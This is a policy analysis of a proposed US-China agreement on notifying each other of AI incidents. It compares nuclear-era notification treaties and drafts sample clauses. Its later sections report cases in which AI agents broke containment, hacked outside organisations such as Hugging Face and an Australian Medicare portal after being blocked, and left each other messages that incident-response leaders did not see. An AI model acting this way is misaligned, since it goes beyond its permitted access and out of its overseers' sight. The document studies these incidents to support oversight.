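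The agreement sets no deadline in hours for a notice and does not list what one must contain. It gives neither side a right to inspect anything and sets no penalty for silence or for a false notice. The receiver need not acknowledge a notice, answer a question or hold its fire. Nothing in the agreement protects the information from disclosure to others. The negotiators could accept some of these gaps because each government owned its nuclear weapons and had its own forces to report on them. Governments do not own the AI systems that private companies build, and have no forces of their own to report on them.

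### Rules of conduct at sea, 1972

The Incidents at Sea Agreement is the usual model for proposals on military AI, but it is mostly about how ships and aircraft behave. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) lists remaining "well clear to avoid risk of collision" among the agreement's commitments. FAS also lists bans on simulated attacks and on illuminating the bridges of the other side's ships. Each navy also gives notice, as a rule three to five days ahead, of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft, and sends information on incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals.

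The agreement also provides for a yearly meeting to review how it is working. The first led to a 1973 protocol that extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, though he had an interest in saying so. Eleven US allies also concluded such agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

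According to Smith in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the negotiations took just two nine-day sessions because naval staffs conducted them away from political attention. AI has no equivalent of those staffs, since most of the expertise is outside government. An AI agreement could still easily copy the annual review, which would give the two governments a regular chance to correct a badly chosen trigger for notification.

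### The 1986 convention

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted five months after Chernobyl, is a multilateral treaty run through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* reports 136 parties, including a few international organisations. The convention is the most detailed of the five texts, and the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) reproduces it in full.

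The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to notify others when an accident meets two conditions. The accident must involve one of six listed kinds of facility or activity, from reactors to the use of radioisotopes in space. It must also have caused, or be able to cause, a release across a border that could matter for another state's radiological safety. The facility may belong to the state or to "persons or legal entities under its jurisdiction or control", so a government must also report a private company's accident. The 1971 US-Soviet agreement had no need to cover private companies.

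The state concerned must notify the IAEA and any state that the accident has physically affected or may affect. It does not have to notify a state that might only misread the event. The 1971 negotiators, by contrast, were concerned about misreading and ignored contamination. An AI accident can do damage across a border and also look like an attack, so an AI agreement needs to require notice both to states that may be physically affected and to states that might misread the event.

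The convention also separates the first alert from the details. A state must "forthwith" report the nature, time and, where appropriate, exact place of the accident. It must then "promptly" supply further information, including the facility, the assumed or established cause, the likely course of events, the character of the release, monitoring results and protective measures. The state has to give only what is "then available" to it, and must send updates until the emergency ends. It must also respond promptly, as far as reasonably practicable, when an affected state asks for more. Contact points must be available continuously. For AI, the most valuable part is the permission to send an incomplete notice, because the cause often takes longest to find.

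The list of facilities does not include nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, states "may" notify others of accidents that the main duty doesn't cover. Egypt's declaration on ratifying, as recorded by the IAEA, refers to official statements by China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States that they were ready to notify voluntarily. In the note from the Resident Representative of China to the IAEA (1986), dated 24 November, China affirmed that it "will notify on a voluntary basis" other nuclear accidents that might have radiological effects across borders. The note doesn't mention weapons, though they are the most obvious omission from the main duty.

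### India and Pakistan, 2007

India and Pakistan combined the two earlier models in their *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons*, signed in New Delhi on 21 February 2007 and published by India's Ministry of External Affairs. Like the 1971 agreement, it requires immediate notice of a weapons accident that could create a risk of nuclear war, and it repeats the promise to avoid actions that the other side could misinterpret. It also takes up the 1986 convention's phrase "jurisdiction or control" and its concern with fallout. Each country has to report only its own accidents, and the agreement leaves out the words "unauthorized" and "unexplained", along with any duty to report unidentified objects on a warning system.

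The trigger for notification is badly drafted. The first paragraph of Article 2 refers to fallout "with adverse consequences for both sides", which, read literally, would exclude fallout that harmed only the neighbour. A second paragraph limits the duty to accidents that may cause a significant release across a border or "have security implication for the other Party". Almost any accident with a nuclear weapon has some security implication for a neighbouring rival, so the sentence meant to narrow the duty may widen it. An AI agreement that defined its trigger twice would risk the same problem.

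The confidentiality clause bars either side from passing information from a notice to a third country without the other's consent, except where the information concerns the environment, public health or safety. Under the 1986 rule, a receiver may use the information freely unless the sender gave it in confidence. The stricter clause is the better one to copy for AI because a notice can reveal so much, but it needs an exception wide enough for the receiver to warn other countries if their systems share a software flaw that the notice describes.

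The agreement lasts for five years at a time, and either side can leave on six months' notice. *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2017) reports that India and Pakistan renewed it in 2012 and again for 2017 to 2022. Each renewal lets them show that they still want the arrangement, but the duty could lapse if a renewal date falls during a dispute.

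| Agreement | Trigger | Addressee | Deadline | Contents | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet hotline, 1963 | None | The other head of government | None for sending; "prompt delivery" on arrival | None | Binding, but only on running the line |
| US-Soviet accidents agreement, 1971 | Incident with a possible nuclear detonation; unidentified objects or interference on warning systems; planned launches | The other party, mainly by hotline | "Immediately"; launches "in advance" | None listed | Binding, no end date |
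| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Planned dangerous actions; incidents between the forces | Naval attachés, for incidents | Usually three to five days ahead, for planned actions | The planned action or the incident | Binding, with annual review |
| IAEA convention, 1986 | Accident at a listed facility with a possible release across a border | States that may be affected, and the IAEA | "Forthwith", then "promptly" | Nature, time and place, then a longer list | Binding; voluntary for other accidents |
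| India-Pakistan, 2007 | Weapons accident with a risk of fallout or nuclear war | The other party, by existing hotlines | "Immediately" | "Relevant information" | Binding for five years, renewable |

### How fast, and about what

None of the five agreements sets a deadline in hours for reporting an accident. A duty to notify "immediately" is easy for governments to accept because nobody can say exactly when they have broken it. It is also unclear when the time for reporting starts. For the runaway agent, it could start when the agent broke out, when the company noticed, or when an official in Washington heard about it.

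A fixed number of hours would make it clear to both sides when a notice is late, and it would give the American government a reason to demand fast reports from its companies. But officials tend to treat a limit as the time they have, and a notice that arrives just inside a 24-hour limit is of little use to engineers who have been fighting an intruder since the previous morning. An agreement can combine the two wordings, with "immediately" as the rule and a number of hours as the outer limit, counted from when the government learns of the event. Separating the alarm from the details, as the 1986 agreement does, makes a short limit realistic.

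Governments could be required to report only their own accidents, as in 1986 and 2007, or also unexplained events that they detect, as in 1971. The wider duty would cover Ruhl's example of a third country's AI system out of control, and it would help when the victim knows more than the country of origin. But unidentified intruders appear on computer networks far more often than unidentified objects appear on missile warning screens. A duty to report every intruder would overwhelm the hotline and tell the other side's hackers which of their operations had been discovered. The optional wording of Article 5 suits intrusions better. China could ask Washington about the intruder if it wished, and a clause modelled on the 1986 convention would oblige Washington to answer.

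An agreement can also define the trigger by a closed list or a general description. A list settles most arguments in advance, and in 1986 it was unlikely to go out of date quickly because the kinds of nuclear facility change slowly. A list of AI systems written in 2024 would not have clearly covered the agents of 2026. A general description of the accident's effect, followed by a few non-exhaustive examples, would last longer.

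### Binding or voluntary

In practice, a binding duty to notify differs less from a voluntary one than the terms suggest. The 1971 and 2007 agreements are binding but provide no penalty or court. The 1986 convention allows a party to take a dispute that is still unsettled after a year to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of this when it joins, as North Korea did.

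If Washington had a binding duty to report accidents and said nothing while an American AI agent was in a Chinese power grid, Beijing could call that a breach, whereas it could conclude nothing from the silence if every notice were optional. A binding duty also gives officials a stronger case for demanding a company's logs, and it is harder for a new administration to let it lapse, as happened to the Geneva channel. It can also take effect quickly, as the 1971 agreement did on the day it was signed.

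The main argument for a voluntary duty is that an official who has missed a legal deadline has a reason to hide the accident altogether, while one who sends a voluntary notice late has broken no law. Governments may also accept a wider trigger if it doesn't bind them. China's record supports the voluntary approach. It reportedly opposed early drafts of the 2014 code for naval encounters in the Pacific because they referred to legal standing, and later joined a version that gCaptain's *Pacific Accord on Maritime Code Could Help Prevent Conflicts* describes as non-binding.

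What "voluntary" means in the AI proposals, a question raised earlier, depends on the verb. "Shall notify" creates a duty, while "may notify" lets the sender decide each time whether to notify. China's 1986 formula, "will notify on a voluntary basis", falls between them. China states that it intends to notify but accepts no legal duty, so other states can object politically, but not legally, if it stays silent.

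The best precedent for the United States and China is probably the 1986 compromise on nuclear accidents, which China has already accepted. Under a similar agreement on AI, the two states would be bound to report a narrow class of accidents and would declare that they will voluntarily report the military ones that neither will put under a treaty. The two kinds of accident will be harder to separate for AI, because a bank and an army can use the same model, while a reactor and a warhead are different objects.

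### The central article rewritten for AI

The following draft is an illustration. Neither government has proposed it, and the twelve hours are a placeholder.

> Each Party shall notify the other of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained action by an AI system under its jurisdiction or control that is causing or may soon cause serious harm in the other's territory, or that the other could reasonably take for a deliberate attack. It shall do so immediately, and no later than twelve hours after its government learns of the action, with the facts it then has. It shall make every effort to stop the action, or to have the operator stop it, and shall tell the other Party whether this has worked. A Party that finds an unexplained action on networks in its territory may ask the other for information, and the other shall reply without delay. For systems operated by its armed forces, each Party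 will give such notices voluntarily.

In the case of the agent in the electricity company, the first paragraph would require Washington to send a notice once it knew. If Washington didn't know, the fourth paragraph would let Beijing ask, and the twelve hours would start when Beijing asked.

The 1971 term "detonation" has no equivalent for AI. A nuclear explosion is a single physical event, and nobody has to debate whether it is serious. By including a "possible" detonation, the negotiators could require notification before the disaster and still specify exactly which disaster they meant. An AI agent may copy files for a week without anyone noticing, or switch off a substation in a second, and no single event marks the point at which either becomes an accident worth reporting. The phrases "serious harm" and "could reasonably take for" call for judgement instead, and the second requires the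 sender to guess how a rival will interpret the incident.

The 1971 threshold, a risk of nuclear war, is also unsuitable, because hardly any AI accident would reach it when a notice would be most useful. The 2007 threshold, a "security implication", is too low for countries that regard most of each other's advanced technology as a security matter.

Article 2 is also written as if each weapon had one owner. With AI, an American company may train a model that a customer in Singapore runs on servers in Ireland. The phrase "jurisdiction or control" covers more of these cases than ownership would, though it can apply to several governments at once. If the model's weights are open, it may not apply to any government that knows about the accident.

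"Unauthorized" once meant that national leaders had not given the order. With a commercial AI agent, it could also mean that the company had not approved the action or that a customer had broken the terms of use. If an intelligence agency's AI agent strays from an authorized spying mission into a hospital's computer systems, the intrusion is unauthorized, but a truthful notice would reveal the mission. Neither government is likely to send that notice, even if it has signed an agreement requiring it.

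For AI, the duty to "render harmless or destroy" the weapon becomes a duty to try to stop the action, which often only the company can do. Deleting one copy of an AI agent doesn't destroy it if it has made others, and a hasty deletion may erase the logs needed to show that nobody ordered the intrusion.

The draft keeps the word "immediately" but sets the starting point as the moment when the government learns of the action. A government that arranged not to learn of accidents would therefore never be late in reporting them.

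The wording in each language needs as much care as the choice of verbs. The 1971 agreement is equally authentic in English and Russian, so neither version prevails if they differ. If an AI agreement followed this model, the mismatch between "SI" and 人工智能 would become part of the duty to notify unless the text stated that the two terms mean the same thing.

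## Deciding which events must be notified

An official who learns that an American AI agent may be inside a Chinese electricity company must first decide whether the agreement covers the event. So far the two governments have given little guidance. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reports that the American proposal of 20 September concerned AI incidents that could affect national security. Each government decides for itself what affects its security. The later wording that EconoTimes attributed to Bessent, a serious incident involving a side's own models, is no more precise.

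The trigger for notification can depend on the harm done, on whether anyone intended the event, on the kind of AI system involved, or on the risk that the other side will mistake the event for an attack. A drafter can combine these tests, but they require different facts, and the people who have those facts are often outside the state that must decide whether to notify.

### Harm done

Most laws on AI incidents use some measure of harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applies a set of reporting criteria to ten incidents and compares the criteria with existing law. It cites California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, as having one of the highest thresholds, at more than 50 people killed or badly hurt or more than $1 billion in property losses. News of an accident that large would reach Beijing before any notice did. The European Union's rules on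 computer failures in finance use several lower thresholds side by side, such as 100,000 affected clients, a duration of 24 hours, or effects in at least two member states.

An unofficial memo, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, proposes a far lower threshold. Governments would report any AI failure that kills or seriously harms more than one person, costs more than $200,000, or seriously breaches or disrupts critical infrastructure for over an hour. A driverless taxi crash that badly injured two passengers in Phoenix would qualify, although Beijing has no use for that notice. Governments would also have to report within 48 hours of the incident itself. If an American company took three days to notice that its agent had escaped, Washington would miss the deadline before it learned of the escape.

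Karson and Koh define an AI incident without using numbers, as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". The harm need not have happened yet. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a model whose performance declines over months, because they call for sustained repair work rather than an emergency response.

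If the Chinese engineers can expel the intruder themselves, the event may never require a large-scale response, so under this definition an American official could reasonably conclude that there was nothing to report. But Beijing might misread a small, unexplained intrusion into an electricity company.

The sender is also badly placed to judge harm. The electricity company knows whether the power went out, but the American company knows only what its agent was doing. Gomez and colleagues found that even within a country, developers see the dangerous behaviour but not its consequences, while the people who see the consequences can't see what caused them. This gap in knowledge is wider across a border, because a Chinese utility is unlikely to tell American investigators how much damage it suffered.

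A harm test lets officials act without knowing what caused an event, and it covers serious crimes as well as malfunctions, but it misses events that cause harm only later. Under SB 53, according to Gomez and colleagues, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, and by then nobody can get the weights back.

### An unintended cause

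A trigger limited to unintended events would cover an agent that entered the electricity company, looked around and did no damage. It would leave out a criminal's misuse of a model and the theft of a model, because both are intentional. It would also cover every wrong answer from a chatbot, so it needs a minimum level of harm or danger as well.

Only the sender can say what it intended, and even the sender may need days to be sure what its companies and agencies were doing. Gomez and colleagues considered 27 criteria for reporting and rejected intent, partly because officials can rarely establish it when they first assess an event. They point to the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which require governments to report certain outbreaks, whether natural or deliberate. The word "unexplained" in the 1971 agreement deals with most of this difficulty.

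The same difficulty arises if the agreement excludes hostile acts by states, as Karson and Koh recommend. One of the ten test cases is an espionage campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against critical infrastructure in several countries. The United States would hardly report that to China as an accident, so some exclusion makes sense. But attribution takes time and governments dispute it, so a government that kept quiet about an accident could later claim it had suspected foreign sabotage. A carefully drafted agreement would therefore apply the exclusion only after the sender has formally accused another state.

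### The kind of system

The agreement could instead name the systems it covers, such as military autonomous systems and frontier models. This is the quickest test for the sender to apply, because the operator usually knows at once whether its system is on the list. But the victim may be unable to apply it. Engineers at the electricity company might see an intruder without being able to tell whether it runs on a frontier model, an older model or no AI model.

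A notification rule based on a list of frontier systems would miss accidents involving ordinary ones. A modest model with access to the right passwords can do more damage than a frontier model without them. Last year's frontier model may also drop off the list while thousands of companies still use it.

The World Health Organization keeps a more useful kind of list, based on events. A government must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza, regardless of which laboratory or hospital it came from. Gomez and colleagues propose an AI equivalent with three entries: a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone takes a model's weights, or a developer loses control of its system. They would require a report before any harm occurs. They argue that there is little time to intervene and that no single organisation can see both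 the danger and its results.

The United States and China would find the entry on stolen weights the hardest to accept, because a notice would reveal to a rival which laboratory had weak security, and the thief might be working for that rival. Loss of control is a better candidate if the duty applies only when the agent has left the developer's own systems. Otherwise, states would also have to report an agent that deleted its own company's files.

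### The risk that the event looks like an attack

The remaining test follows directly from the purpose of the agreement. It covers a harmless intrusion into a power grid and a drone that crosses a border, but not the taxi in Phoenix. It also excludes disasters that nobody would blame on the other government, including some that both governments would want to know about, such as a model that has given a terrorist group working instructions for a weapon.

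Its weakness is that the sender has to judge what the receiver will think. An American official who knows that nobody ordered the intrusion may find it hard to imagine that Beijing suspects otherwise. The receiver's interpretation also changes with events. Chinese commanders might ignore a strange signal in a quiet month but treat the same signal as the start of an attack during a crisis over Taiwan.

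A drafter can remove much of the guesswork by writing the warning signs into the text. A definition could read as follows, again only as an illustration:

> An event counts as one that the other Party could take for an attack if an AI system has entered or interfered with a network of that Party's government, armed forces or critical infrastructure without permission, or has sent a weapon, ship, aircraft or vehicle into that Party's territory or towards its forces.

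The official then has to find out where the system went, which the company's logs may show, instead of guessing at the mood in Beijing. But the official still depends on the company, and Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that frontier companies in both countries currently don't give their governments the information that notices would require.

### Eight events, four triggers

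The table applies each trigger separately to eight events. The "harm" trigger uses the memo's figures, "unintended" includes unexplained events, "system" means a military autonomous system or a frontier model, and "attack" uses the warning signs above.

Four of the events are real and the other four are invented. The espionage campaign comes from Gomez and colleagues, as do two smaller cases from their test set. In one, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, an AI coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution, and nobody has identified the agent's operator or the model behind it. The fourth real event is Anthropic's disclosure in July 2026 that internal models had hacked outside organisations.

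| Event | Harm | Unintended | System | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A military drone strays over the border through a software fault and damages nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thieves copy the weights of a frontier model | No, until someone uses them | No | Yes | No |
| A criminal uses a frontier model to shut down hospitals in the other country | Yes, after an hour | No | Yes, if anyone can identify the model | Yes |
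| State-linked spies use a commercial AI agent against infrastructure | Possibly, as a serious breach | No | Probably | Yes, and correctly |
| A company's internal models hack outside organisations (Anthropic) | Depends on the damage | Yes | Yes | Only if they reach sensitive networks in the other country |
| A third country's government institute tests a frontier model, and the agent enters a Chinese ministry's network | Depends on the damage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
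| A platform for AI agents leaves its database exposed (Moltbook) | No | Yes | No | No |
| A coding agent of unknown origin targets a software maintainer | No | Yes, as unexplained | Unknown | No |

The harm test clearly covers only one of the eight cases, and it misses the drone, which could get people killed. The system test covers most of them, including the theft, but whether it applies often depends on something the victim can't find out. The attack test covers the drone, the hospitals and the government institute, where silence would be most dangerous, and leaves out the two small cases. It is the best single test of the four for this agreement. Its main gap is the theft of weights, which a separate optional clause could cover.

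The hospital case needs a further limit. Criminals increasingly use AI models for routine work, so a duty to report every AI-assisted break-in would eventually cover ordinary cybercrime. The agreement could require states to report misuse only when an AI system carried out most of the break-in itself.

Gomez and colleagues sort events into three groups. They would escalate the most serious, send an alert about those that reveal a wider risk, and discard the rest. The espionage campaign falls into the top group, and the Moltbook database and the coding agent fall into the middle one. A bilateral agreement could adopt this approach by using "shall notify" for events that meet the attack test and "may notify" for the middle group, so that officials wouldn't have to decide yes or no in every doubtful case.

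### Shared definitions

Any of these triggers would be easier to apply with an agreed definition of an AI incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus on one as of July 2025. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries and don't include China, found that regulators and databases differ on whether near misses count and whether harm must have occurred, according to Gomez and colleagues.

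The OECD has also produced a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents. Karson and Koh suggest it as one of three sources for a shared notification template, alongside the AI Incident Database and a harm framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington. Such a template would let American and Chinese officials describe events under the same headings. They would still need their own threshold for notification, because a framework for describing incidents doesn't determine which ones a government must report to a rival.

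### How many notices a year

The choice of threshold also affects how busy the line will be. No government publishes a count of events like these, so an estimate must start from a public list. The AI Incident Database takes reports from the public and numbers each entry. In the test set of Gomez and colleagues, entry 1253 concerns figures on users' mental health that OpenAI published in October 2025. The highest entry number in the set is 1375, and their review of the law stops in April 2026. That is 122 entries in about six months, or about 240 a year. As a check, 1,375 entries over the five years since the database's founder described it in 2021 is 275 a year. A round figure of 250 a year is close enough for this estimate.

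The remaining steps rest on assumed shares, which a reader can replace with others.

| Step | Low threshold (the memo's figures) | High threshold (urgent large-scale response) |
|---|---|---|
| New entries a year | 250 | 250 |
| Involving an American or Chinese system: four in five | 200 | 200 |
| Serious enough | One in four: 50 | One in a hundred: 2 |
| Reaching the other country, or likely to look like an attack on it | One in ten: 5 | One in four: 0.5 |

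Without a border condition, the low threshold produces about one notice a week and the high one about two a year. With the condition, those rates fall to five a year and one every two years. Doubling or halving any of the shares changes the totals, but the gap between the columns stays wide.

Only the one-in-a-hundred figure has some evidence behind it. Gomez and colleagues picked ten incidents from a stretch of about 700 database entries and judged that five needed international coordination. That is 0.7 per cent of the entries, which is probably too low because they chose the ten to cover different risks and didn't search the database for every serious incident. Under Karson and Koh's definition, however, four of the five would not qualify, because three were operations linked to the Chinese or Russian state and one was psychological harm that built up slowly among chatbot users. The fifth,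 a flood of sexualised deepfakes from the chatbot Grok, is arguable, but the Chinese government wouldn't mistake it for an attack. On that record, the high threshold with a border condition might have produced no notices in almost three years.

But the record is a poor guide to the future. Wei and Heim describe the AI Incident Database and similar databases as voluntary and crowdsourced, with little participation from industry. Most of the AI Incident Database's leading contributors come from civil society. An accident inside a laboratory won't appear unless somebody talks about it, and Chinese accidents are probably even less visible. The sample also ends before the disclosures of July 2026. A single entry can cover thousands of events: Grok produced about 6,700 of the images an hour at its peak. Agents are spreading quickly, so the true figures could soon be several times higher.

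A staffed office could read one notice a week, but most would concern events like the taxi in Phoenix, and the one about the power grid could be delayed among them. Each notice would also give the other side's intelligence service something to study. If notices came only every two years, the people who handled the last one might have moved to other posts. Regular test messages, or the routine exchanges that Karson and Koh recommend, would help with that.

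The border condition is the better way to reduce the number of notices. Raising the damage threshold from low to high would remove more notices, but some of those removed would be about intrusions into Chinese hospitals or power companies. Requiring an effect in the other country removes mainly domestic accidents, so a drafter can then set the damage threshold low or leave it out.

### Near misses

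Wei and Heim divide the development of an incident into stages, one of which is the near miss. A gap in the containment of a test environment is a hazard. When the company runs an agent inside that environment, the hazard becomes a situation. If the agent gets out and reaches the electricity company's login page before an engineer stops it, that is a near miss. If it switches off a substation, that is a harm event. Wei and Heim count both near misses and harm events as incidents.

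Aviation investigators examine near misses under a no-blame rule, but no binding AI framework requires anyone to report AI near misses, according to Gomez and colleagues. Their test for a near miss covers a narrowly averted incident that reveals a weakness other systems may share. Rivals can use a simpler test based on whether the near miss left traces that the other side may have seen. If it did, the sender should explain them, because an attempted break-in can look as hostile as a successful one. Notification should be optional if the near miss stayed inside the company, since a notice would reveal a weakness without clearing up any misunderstanding.

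Small events can also add up. An agent might probe fifty Chinese companies for two minutes each and do no measurable harm to any of them, while the Chinese authorities, who see all fifty probes, suspect a campaign. SB 53 applies to single incidents, but the EU's financial rules require firms to combine incidents with the same root cause. An AI agreement should likewise require the sender to count everything one faulty agent did as one event.

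### Unknown causes

Sometimes nobody knows whether an AI system was involved. Gomez and colleagues ask this first and allow answers at different levels of confidence, but an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin was still excluded because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. That may be the right result for a safety database, but it is risky for a hotline, because confirming that an intruder is an AI agent could take longer than the other side is willing to wait.

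The duty to notify should therefore start when officials have reasonable grounds to suspect that an AI system caused the event. Some notices will turn out to be about human hackers or broken software. The sender can withdraw those, though this will cause some embarrassment.

### Accidents in a third country

In the government institute's case, the institute runs the agent, an American company built the model, and the servers may be in yet another country. A bilateral agreement doesn't bind the institute's government. Whether it binds Washington in this case depends on the wording. Bessent's phrase about a side's own models would seem to cover an American model wherever it is run. The phrase "jurisdiction or control" would cover it only if Washington has some authority over the company's part in the test.

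The broader reading is safer here, because the Chinese ministry would trace the model to an American company and wonder whether the American government was involved. In such a case, Washington should have to report whatever it learns about an American model, even if the operator is foreign. If the institute's government also sends a notice, Beijing will have two notices, which does no harm as long as they agree.

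Extending notification to accidents that affect only third countries would be a mistake. When OpenAI's model entered an Australian government system, it was Australia that needed the explanation, not China.

### Open models without a responsible operator

A notification trigger is hard to apply when the operator is unknown. The software maintainer targeted by the coding agent could read what it published, but nobody could say who ran it or which model it used. If the duty to notify fell on the country where a model was developed, China would be answerable for everyone who had ever downloaded an openly released Chinese model, and it would refuse to sign.

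The duty to notify can fall on the government that learns that the operator or the servers are in its territory. The developer's government would only have to answer when the other side asks what the model can do and whether the developer knows of similar cases. Americans would gain more from such answers at first, since most strong open models are Chinese, but American companies publish open models too.

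Publishing a powerful open model shouldn't itself trigger a notice. Everyone can see the release, and treating it as an accident would reopen the argument over open weights that a narrow agreement is meant to avoid.

### Classified military systems

Notification triggers borrowed from civilian law tend to exclude military systems. Gomez and colleagues followed the exclusions in existing regulation and proposed none of their own, so their case on the Israeli army's reported use of AI to select targets was excluded at the second question. That is normal for a civilian regulator, but in a notification agreement between Washington and Beijing, the same exclusion would leave out the stray drone, which passes three of the four tests.

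The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions doesn't appear to require either side to tell the other when a system acts without a human. The Reuters report of it mentions no such duty.

A notification rule based on the kind of system works worst for secret weapons, because a notice would confirm that the weapon exists and counts as autonomous. A rule based on where the system went would require much less disclosure. An American commander could tell the Chinese side that an uncrewed aircraft had crossed the line by mistake, give its position and course, and say that it had no orders to attack, all without mentioning AI. Neither military is likely to accept a binding duty to send such a message, but under a voluntary arrangement on these terms they would have to admit only what the other side's radar already shows.

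## Getting the facts to the government in time

When a military drone strays over a border, the government that owns it has its own people watching, but when a company's agent gets into a Chinese power grid, Washington depends on the company to report it. Someone at the company has to notice that something is wrong and trace it to the company's own agent. The company then has to tell a government office, officials have to decide that the event meets the trigger for notification, and someone has to send the notice. The twelve-hour limit in the draft article covers only the last two steps, because it runs from the moment the government learns of the event. In two well-documented cases from 2026, most of the delay came before those two steps.

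### Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents

| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal, Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11 to 13 July | 19 June (18 June in the United States) |
| OpenAI traces it to its own agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learns of the break-in | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 24 September, from the Australian prime minister |

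The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the attack. The Medicare dates come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament in November. Some early coverage, including KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), dated the Medicare break-in a month later, to 18 July.

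OpenAI had warnings before its agents reached Hugging Face. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the company's research network. Staff linked the scanning to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store. They took it offline, blocked the routes the agents had used, and resumed testing two days later. On 8 July agents began getting out through a different flaw. Hacking tests normally set off alarms, so staff had an innocent explanation for each one. Agents had also been leaving one another messages since May. Some employees had seen the messages, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about them.

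OpenAI found the cause nine days after the attack began. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face went to the police without knowing who was behind the intrusion. The day after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July a separate alert prompted an investigation, and the next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored on another company's platform. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and its own evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies made the connection within a day of comparing their evidence.

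An American AI company and a Chinese electricity company are unlikely to compare such evidence themselves, so their governments would have to do it for them. This is a strong reason to let the victim's government ask questions over the hotline before anyone has sent a notice.

### How 83 days passed before Canberra heard

The Medicare agent had instructions to research medical spending. When an Australian website blocked its access to some data, it hacked into another website. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the hack, then at least 29 more to tell Australia. The Australian government took another nine days to tell the prime minister's office.

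According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing the records of billions of past agent runs, a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI might never have looked without that attack, and Australia's security agencies had not noticed the break-in.

A company that has found such an event still has reasons to wait before reporting it. It wants to be sure of its facts and avoid bad publicity, and its lawyers want to limit what it admits. Australia's government ordered an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, which may make the next company more cautious about reporting. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems in other industries both help people learn from accidents and hold companies responsible, because the threat of fines discourages companies from reporting. A government that mainly wants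 a fast warning could promise not to use the first report as evidence against the company that made it.

OpenAI sent its email at 2.42am on 10 September to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff opened it almost 36 hours later during a daily check. After the weekend they confirmed the flaw, graded the incident as low impact and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, the institute after a ministerial aide suggested bringing it in "as we will get asked when they were advised". Ministers weren't confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September, 95 days after the break-in.

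The "low impact" judgement was technically fair, because the agent had taken no patient records. The prime minister still told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of his "extreme concern". Officials who grade events by damage will be slow to report such events to their leaders, even when the leaders would want to know at once.

OpenAI, not the American government, told the Australian government about this accident. Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, said that reports must be timely, complete and properly addressed, and that OpenAI's wasn't, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. But one advantage of direct contact was that Australian officials could ring OpenAI's local team and then question its engineers in San Francisco.

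In the electricity case, direct contact could also get technical facts to China sooner than diplomats would. It couldn't replace a notice from Washington, because a company can't speak for American intelligence agencies. It could leave American officials answering questions from Beijing about an accident they hadn't heard of. A domestic rule should therefore require companies to tell their own government no later than they tell a foreign one.

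### What companies must report, and how fast

No law in the table below would have alerted the US government to the Hugging Face attack in time. At a hearing on 10 August, an official of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, the state's law on frontier models, according to Mission Local. The law has been in force since January (Fortune, 2026).

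New York's RAISE Act has a reporting window of about 72 hours, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European deadlines come from the July 2025 text of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and the Chinese deadlines come from the measures on cybersecurity incident reporting that the Cyberspace Administration of China issued in September 2025.

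| Law or plan | What counts | Who receives the report | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", including some thefts of model weights and losses of control | The state's Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority if lives are at risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes |
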